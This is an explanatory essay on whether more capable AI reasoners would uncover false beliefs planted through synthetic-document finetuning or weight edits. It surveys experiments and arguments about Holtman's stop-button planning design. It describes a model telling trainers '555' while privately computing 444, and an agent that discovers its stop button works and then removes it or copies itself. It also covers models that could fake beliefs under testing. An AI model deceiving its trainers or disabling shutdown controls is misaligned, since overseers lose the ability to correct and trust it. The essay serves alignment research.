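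## Would a more capable reasoner find the falsehood out?

Many of the planted falsehoods that lasted did so because nothing prompted the model to check them against its other beliefs. A better reasoner might check them unprompted. It could notice that a claim doesn't fit its other beliefs, work out which of them to give up, and drop the claim without being shown new evidence.

### One wrong sum

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) discusses how to get an artificial general intelligence (AI that can match or exceed people at solving problems in general) to let people shut it down. Yudkowsky thinks this runs against the way a capable planner reasons, because a machine that has been switched off can't achieve its goals. He compares the task to taking a system that has learned the general rules of arithmetic and getting it to say that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. Training might achieve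 this for a particular range of problems, but he expects the exception to break when the system meets new problems far outside that range.

In Yudkowsky's argument, the sum stands for an unnatural goal, not a planted belief. But the argument should apply even better to beliefs, because he thinks the world corrects beliefs in a way it doesn't correct goals: "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." His earlier essay *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008) argues more generally that causes and laws connect facts to one another, so protecting one lie requires others.

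### How the exception spreads

Suppose a system accepts that 222 + 222 = 555 and keeps one ordinary rule, that raising either number by one raises the total by one. It can then work out that

222 + 223 = 556,

223 + 223 = 557,

221 + 222 = 554.

If it keeps lowering both numbers until each reaches zero, it takes 444 steps, and the total falls from 555 to 111. So 0 + 0 = 111, and every sum comes out 111 too high.

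If the system also keeps its belief that 0 + 0 = 0, then 0 = 111. Dividing both sides by 111 gives 0 = 1, and multiplying by any number n gives 0 = n. All numbers would then be equal, so the system has to give up at least one of its beliefs.

| What the system keeps | What happens to the rest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary arithmetic | 222 + 222 = 444 again | Rejected |
| The false sum and the rule about steps of one | Every sum is 111 too high | Absorbed |
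| The false sum and every other ordinary sum | The rule about steps of one fails next to 222 + 222 | Isolated |

The last option doesn't contradict itself, because anyone can define an operation that matches addition for every pair of numbers except one. But that operation works poorly in practice. (222 + 222) + 1 is 556, while 222 + (222 + 1) is 445, so a shopkeeper's total would depend on the order of the items. The operation also miscounts apples, since two crates of 222 hold 444, not 555.

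### Why a good reasoner would notice

A capable system needs to correct its mistakes by tracing failed predictions to their source and changing it. If it predicts 555 apples and counts 444, it will trace the error to the false sum. Telling it "555" once is therefore not enough to make the false belief last. Someone also has to exempt the sum from error correction and then protect that exemption, because a system that improves its own methods may treat the exemption as another mistake.

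The system also has to look for general rules and compare them with particular cases, or it couldn't handle a problem it hadn't seen. That comparison would expose the exception even without any apples. Two 111s make 222 and four 111s make 444, so two 222s should make 444.

The system can satisfy its trainers by learning that people want to hear "555" in reply to this one question, while it goes on calculating with 444. Even if the trainers blocked it from adding 222 and 222 directly, it could multiply both numbers by 4, add 888 and 888 to get 1,776, and divide by 4. To block every such workaround, the trainers would have to damage its arithmetic in general.

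Such a system has compartmentalised the falsehood, which now controls its statements but not its actions. The language models that calculated with a false law of gravity showed the opposite pattern, because they rejected the law when asked to judge it. If they had been checking their calculations against their other knowledge, as the argument assumes a good reasoner will, they should have discarded the false law first.

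### An agent that plans with a false map

Yudkowsky strongly suspects that if someone built a dim AI that thinks 2 + 2 = 5 and then made it much more intelligent, it would come to know that the answer is 4, or start to act in important ways as if it did. He was arguing with the researcher Koen Holtman, who thinks a designer can quite easily make an AGI use a false model of the world, and may have good reason to.

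Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes agents that learn about the real world but choose their actions by planning in a different, imaginary one. For an emergency stop button, the design that he outlined to Yudkowsky works roughly like this:

1. The agent learns an accurate model of the world outside its own computing hardware.
2. The design attaches a false description of that hardware, in which it ignores the stop button.
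3. The agent works out which action would best achieve its goal in this combined, partly imaginary world.
4. It performs that action in the real world, where the button works.

An agent that plans as though the button did nothing has no reason to disable it or to stop people from reaching it. Holtman accepts that this is a form of incoherence, though he considers it much milder than believing that 2 + 2 = 5. He also accepts that it has side effects. For instance, the agent has no reason to keep the button working.

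The error correction that would remove the false sum does not remove the false description, because observations change the model in step 1 but not the description in step 2. The agent also has few chances to notice the error, because the description differs from what happens only after somebody presses the button, and by then the agent has stopped acting.

It is doubtful that this counts as a false belief. Holtman distinguishes between a model used as a theory and one used as a specification, with the example of a game in which players throw two dice and add up the numbers. If a player throws two ones and writes down 12, that refutes the model if it was a theory of how people play, but if it was a specification of the game, the player has broken the rules. Holtman uses his models to specify agents, so evidence about the real button doesn't count against them.

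Dennett's test gives an at least partly different answer. An observer could predict the agent's actions very well by assuming it believes the button is dead. But if the agent could talk and had also learned how its hardware works, it might describe the button correctly, and the falsehood would then be compartmentalised. If the agent had never learned about its hardware, the false description would be the only one it had, which is about as close to an isolated falsehood as engineers could get.

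That makes self-study the obvious threat. An agent that examined its own hardware could discover that the button works, and might then remove the button or build a copy of itself with a correct model. Holtman answers that any learning agent could model its own workings, but the designer decides whether the planning part uses what it learns. This seems right for the agents he describes, since a discovery that never reaches the planner can't alter the plan, but it depends entirely on keeping learning and planning separate. A language model has no separate planning model for a designer to overwrite, and whatever it learns about itself goes into the same weights as everything else.

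### Longer reasoning

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a language model would talk itself out of a planted falsehood if it had longer to think. They used synthetic documents to plant six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model whose developers had trained it to reason in writing before it answers. Two claims were egregious, two were subtle, and two concerned events before the model's knowledge cutoff. The researchers lengthened its reasoning in four ways:

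- They asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thought.
- They asked for increasingly deep and rigorous analysis.
- They told it to think aloud for a stated time, from five seconds to a full working day.
- They forced it to use an exact number of tokens, by cutting its reasoning short or preventing it from finishing.

In every case, they also told it to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether it contradicted anything else it knew.

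None of this consistently lowered belief in the planted claims. It made little difference even when the model had to choose between full descriptions of the true and false versions. The researchers stopped at about 1,200 tokens, roughly two pages, because the model repeated itself after that.

In one transcript about the claim that cakes bake best at 450°F, the model recalled that 350°F is common advice, compared the two temperatures, and chose 450°F anyway. So it had found the relevant contrary belief, which is the step Fodor thought so hard to explain, but didn't give it enough weight.

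As a rough calculation, suppose a model is 99% sure of a planted claim and recalls three such memories, independent of one another and each ten times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The first lowers its confidence to 91%, the second to about 50%, and the third to 9%. Longer reasoning should therefore be able to overturn even a confident belief, provided the model looks for contrary evidence and takes it into account.

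Qwen seldom found the falsehood out. Its reasoning began on one side and ended on the other in no more than 10% of cases. When it switched, it tended to move towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones. That fits the idea that reasoning helps most where a claim conflicts with a lot of other knowledge, but the effect was small.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that training gives reasoning models no incentive to criticise their own deeply held beliefs. Future training might provide one, since better judgment is useful. But it might not, because questioning settled factual beliefs is a fairly specialised skill that most tasks don't require.

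Sutradhar and Roger also had their models reason before answering whenever they measured belief, and the trained models still acted on most of the false claims. Most of these models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the result is little evidence of how strong reasoners would behave.

### Larger models and better-informed ones

In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, larger models were generally no better than smaller ones at rejecting falsehoods. The researchers planted six false claims in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. On direct questions, belief in the claims was close to its maximum at most sizes. On two harder tests, which set the true and false versions side by side, larger models believed the falsehoods as much as smaller ones or more. The researchers also tried OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, the most capable they tested, using invented conversations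 instead of documents, and the method worked best on the largest of these models.

Their explanation is that larger models learn more from the same amount of finetuning. A more "capable" model could be better at absorbing what its training text implies, which would make it more likely to adopt a falsehood, or better at checking whether the text is true, which would make it less likely to. So far, increasing model size has improved absorbing more than checking.

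When given false claims in a prompt, the 27-billion-parameter model that Sutradhar and Roger trained was much more likely than their 8-billion-parameter model to say that a claim came from its instructions. But the two models come from different generations, so size may not be the reason.

Slocum and colleagues then tested whether telling models about synthetic document finetuning would make them doubt the false claims. They trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post explaining the method before planting the claims. For another set, which had already learned the claims, they put the post in the prompt. Neither approach lowered the models' belief in the claims. This isn't very surprising, because someone who learns that one of their 10,000 beliefs was planted has reason to lower their confidence in each by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Knowing that the method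 exists doesn't help without a way to tell which belief came from it.

In the next experiment, the researchers put a warning at the top of every training document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also pointed out which parts were false. The warnings weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the others. Yet models easily recognised such documents as false when asked whether they were trustworthy. The original Llama model also rated many of the unlabelled documents as obviously machine-written, and training on them changed its beliefs anyway. So the models could judge the documents, but either they did not do so during training or their judgment did not affect what they came to believe.

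An instruction to pretend did protect the models. The researchers trained them on conversations that began with the false story, a statement that it was false, and an instruction to pretend it was true. Without that opening, the trained models went back to the truth. The researchers think the training changed how the models play a role, not how they answer sincerely. The protection was only partial when the training used documents instead of conversations.

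Models can learn implausible things. A reader commenting on *Negation Neglect*, a LessWrong post about models that fail to learn negations, points out that models come out of their original training firmly believing in true events that would have seemed very unlikely beforehand. Belief in an egregious falsehood taught through synthetic documents may stay weak because 40,000 documents are few compared with everything that contradicts them.

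### Asking the model what is odd

Slocum and colleagues also asked models directly which false claim they had recently learned. When the training included ordinary web text and a tag on each document, the models could almost never identify the claim. They did better when a second model questioned them over four turns. They also often named the planted belief when asked a simpler question, whether they held any surprising beliefs.

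The models probably mentioned the planted claim because training had made it prominent, not because they were starting to correct themselves. Models trained without those precautions mentioned it about as often when told that they had just learned something *true*. The question about surprises worked because the synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" so often. Still, a reasoner that listed its surprising beliefs and checked each one would have a fair chance of finding the planted claim.

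### False arithmetic that spread

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a case similar to the wrong sum in *Exploring the Hidden Reasoning Process of Large Language Models by Misleading Them*. They finetuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on arithmetic with altered rules. In one version they changed what the digits stood for. In another they added a constant to every sum, so that 4 + 6 = 13 when the constant was 3. The training data contained only bare calculations, but the researchers then tested the models on word problems, such as how many cows a farmer has if he owns 4 and buys 6 more.

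After about 3,000 training examples with the altered digits, models' answers followed the false rules in over 90% of new calculations and generally in over 80% of word problems. The altered addition also spread to word problems. Models that can read images applied altered rules to sums shown in pictures, although their training had included no pictures of false sums.

The models had learned a general rule, whereas Yudkowsky was talking about an exception, so this does not refute him. As the derivation above shows, a system that keeps the false sum and makes the rest of addition fit ends up adding 111 to every total, which is the same kind of rule that Chen and colleagues taught with smaller constants. Such a rule is internally consistent. With a constant of 3, it amounts to adding 3 to each number, adding them in the ordinary way, and subtracting 3 from the result, so 4 + 6 becomes 7 + 9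 − 3 = 13. The researchers changed subtraction to match. A contradiction appears only when the system compares its new addition with something else, such as counting or ordinary multiplication. For example, 6 + 6 is now 15, but 2 × 6 is still 12.

The models also had no opportunity to find that contradiction, because the researchers trained them to answer immediately, without written working. Such working would have included text resembling the false sums and made the test too easy. The experiment does show that a planted rule can affect a model's answers to problems that look nothing like the text that taught the rule.

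Again, more capable models applied the falsehood more widely. With a complicated rule that replaced a + b with a² + b, accuracy on word problems was 20 percentage points lower than on bare calculations for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and 62 points lower for one with 3 billion. The spread also depended on which layers were trained. When the researchers left the later layers of another model unchanged, it still learned the false calculations but largely failed to apply them to word problems, with a gap of as much as 80 points, so the falsehood was much more compartmentalised in that model than in the others.

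### Reasoning back to the old fact

False beliefs implanted by weight edits survive reasoning much less well than those implanted with synthetic documents. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) examined edits to models that reason before answering. An edit could make such a model produce the new answer as its next word, but if the model reasoned first, it often returned to the old fact. Sometimes it invented plausible explanations to keep its reasoning coherent. Editing could also damage the model's general reasoning, so a failed edit doesn't always show that the model recognized the falsehood.

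*CRANE* (2026) reports editing failures in reasoning models that handle both text and images, and argues that the usual tests miss these failures by checking only the final answer. A model can give the edited answer even when its reasoning doesn't support it.

This is some of the best evidence for the view that reasoning exposes planted falsehoods. An edit changes what the model retrieves for one subject in one kind of sentence. When the model reasons at length, it reaches the same fact through many other kinds of sentence, and most of them still lead it to the old version. Synthetic documents supply the false version in those contexts too, so when the model reasons about baking temperatures, it retrieves invented experts and supporting details. Whether the model finds the falsehood out therefore depends on how much of the surrounding story the planter has supplied, as well as how much the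 model thinks.

A model might also catch a planted thought by recognising that it was not its own. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered the written reasoning of recent models and tested whether the models could tell. They did only slightly better than chance and struggled to identify what had changed. They were about as good at spotting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own, which suggests that they relied on oddities in the text and had no special access to how it was produced. Stored beliefs may differ, but a model that can barely detect tampering with its written reasoning seems unlikely to detect it in its weights.

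### Which falsehoods can thinking reach?

In arithmetic, a single rule links every sum to every other, and the links are certain. A reasoner can discover that 222 + 222 is not 555 without outside evidence, and it can't blame the discrepancy on a bad instrument or a dishonest witness.

Greater intelligence works almost entirely against a false belief about arithmetic, but it can also help a reasoner defend a false belief about baking. If cakes baked best at 450°F, they would need less time, ovens would wear out sooner, and millions of printed recipes would be wrong. But none of these consequences follows strictly, so a reasoner can explain away the conflicting evidence. Perhaps the recipes are cautious, or were written for old ovens. Duhem's argument guarantees that an empirical claim always leaves something else to blame. A more capable reasoner is better at finding contradictions, but it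 is also better at thinking of such excuses. The models that defended their planted beliefs in debate were already making excuses of this kind, with help from their documents.

Reasoning alone cannot expose some falsehoods. A model whose training text ends in 2023 cannot work out whether Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025. It may judge a withdrawal unlikely, but checking its beliefs for consistency will not settle the matter, so it would have to look the answer up. A capable agent with a web browser could do so in seconds and expose a falsehood that a far better reasoner without one could not.

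Planting the falsehood in a stronger reasoner would also take more work. If cakes needed frozen butter, shops would stock it differently and cooks would buy it at other times. Documents that include the false recipe but leave the shopping unchanged might convince a model that rarely considers such consequences, but not one that does. Nobody has measured how quickly the work increases with capability.

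The existing tests barely test Yudkowsky's prediction about growth. He expects a falsehood to break when a system becomes much more intelligent *after* accepting it. Slocum and colleagues compared models of different sizes, but each learned the falsehoods at the end of its training. Nutter and colleagues came closer by planting beliefs in a base model before post-training it, and the beliefs survived. But their post-training was short and taught the model to be an assistant, which does little to test whether its beliefs agree. The tests of longer reasoning and model size also used models from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger reasoners have appeared since. If someone repeated the tests on these newer models, I would expect a sharp difference between planted sums and planted recipes, with the sums failing first.

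### A stricter test

Behavioural tests become harder to trust as models improve, because a capable model could infer what its examiners want and behave as if it held the belief without holding it. To get round this, a reader of Wang and colleagues' first account of synthetic document finetuning proposed teaching a model 100 false facts, then training it to tell true facts from false ones, using 50 of the planted falsehoods as examples. The test is whether the model can then identify the other 50 as false.

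The test relies on this kind of training being very efficient at getting a model to use whatever information it has. If the model still can't pick out the remaining falsehoods, it probably wasn't acting when it gave its earlier answers. If it can, some part of it distinguishes what the planters taught it from what it learned elsewhere. The reader doubted that the models in Wang and colleagues' experiments would pass.

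Slocum and colleagues' adversarial probes are the closest thing to this test so far. They too are trained on some planted facts and tested on others, and they missed only claims about recent events. In its summary of the experiments, Anthropic treats accurate probes as a sign that the model's representations "know" which planted statements are false. But a linear probe can only weigh the activations at one point in the network, whereas a model in the proposed test could use all its layers, so it might detect a falsehood that the probe misses.

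The probes may be detecting only traces of the synthetic documents' wording. Even so, Slocum and colleagues raise the possibility that a sufficiently intelligent model that knew about the method might notice which of its beliefs carry such traces and infer that those beliefs are false, without needing to find a contradiction in the claims themselves.
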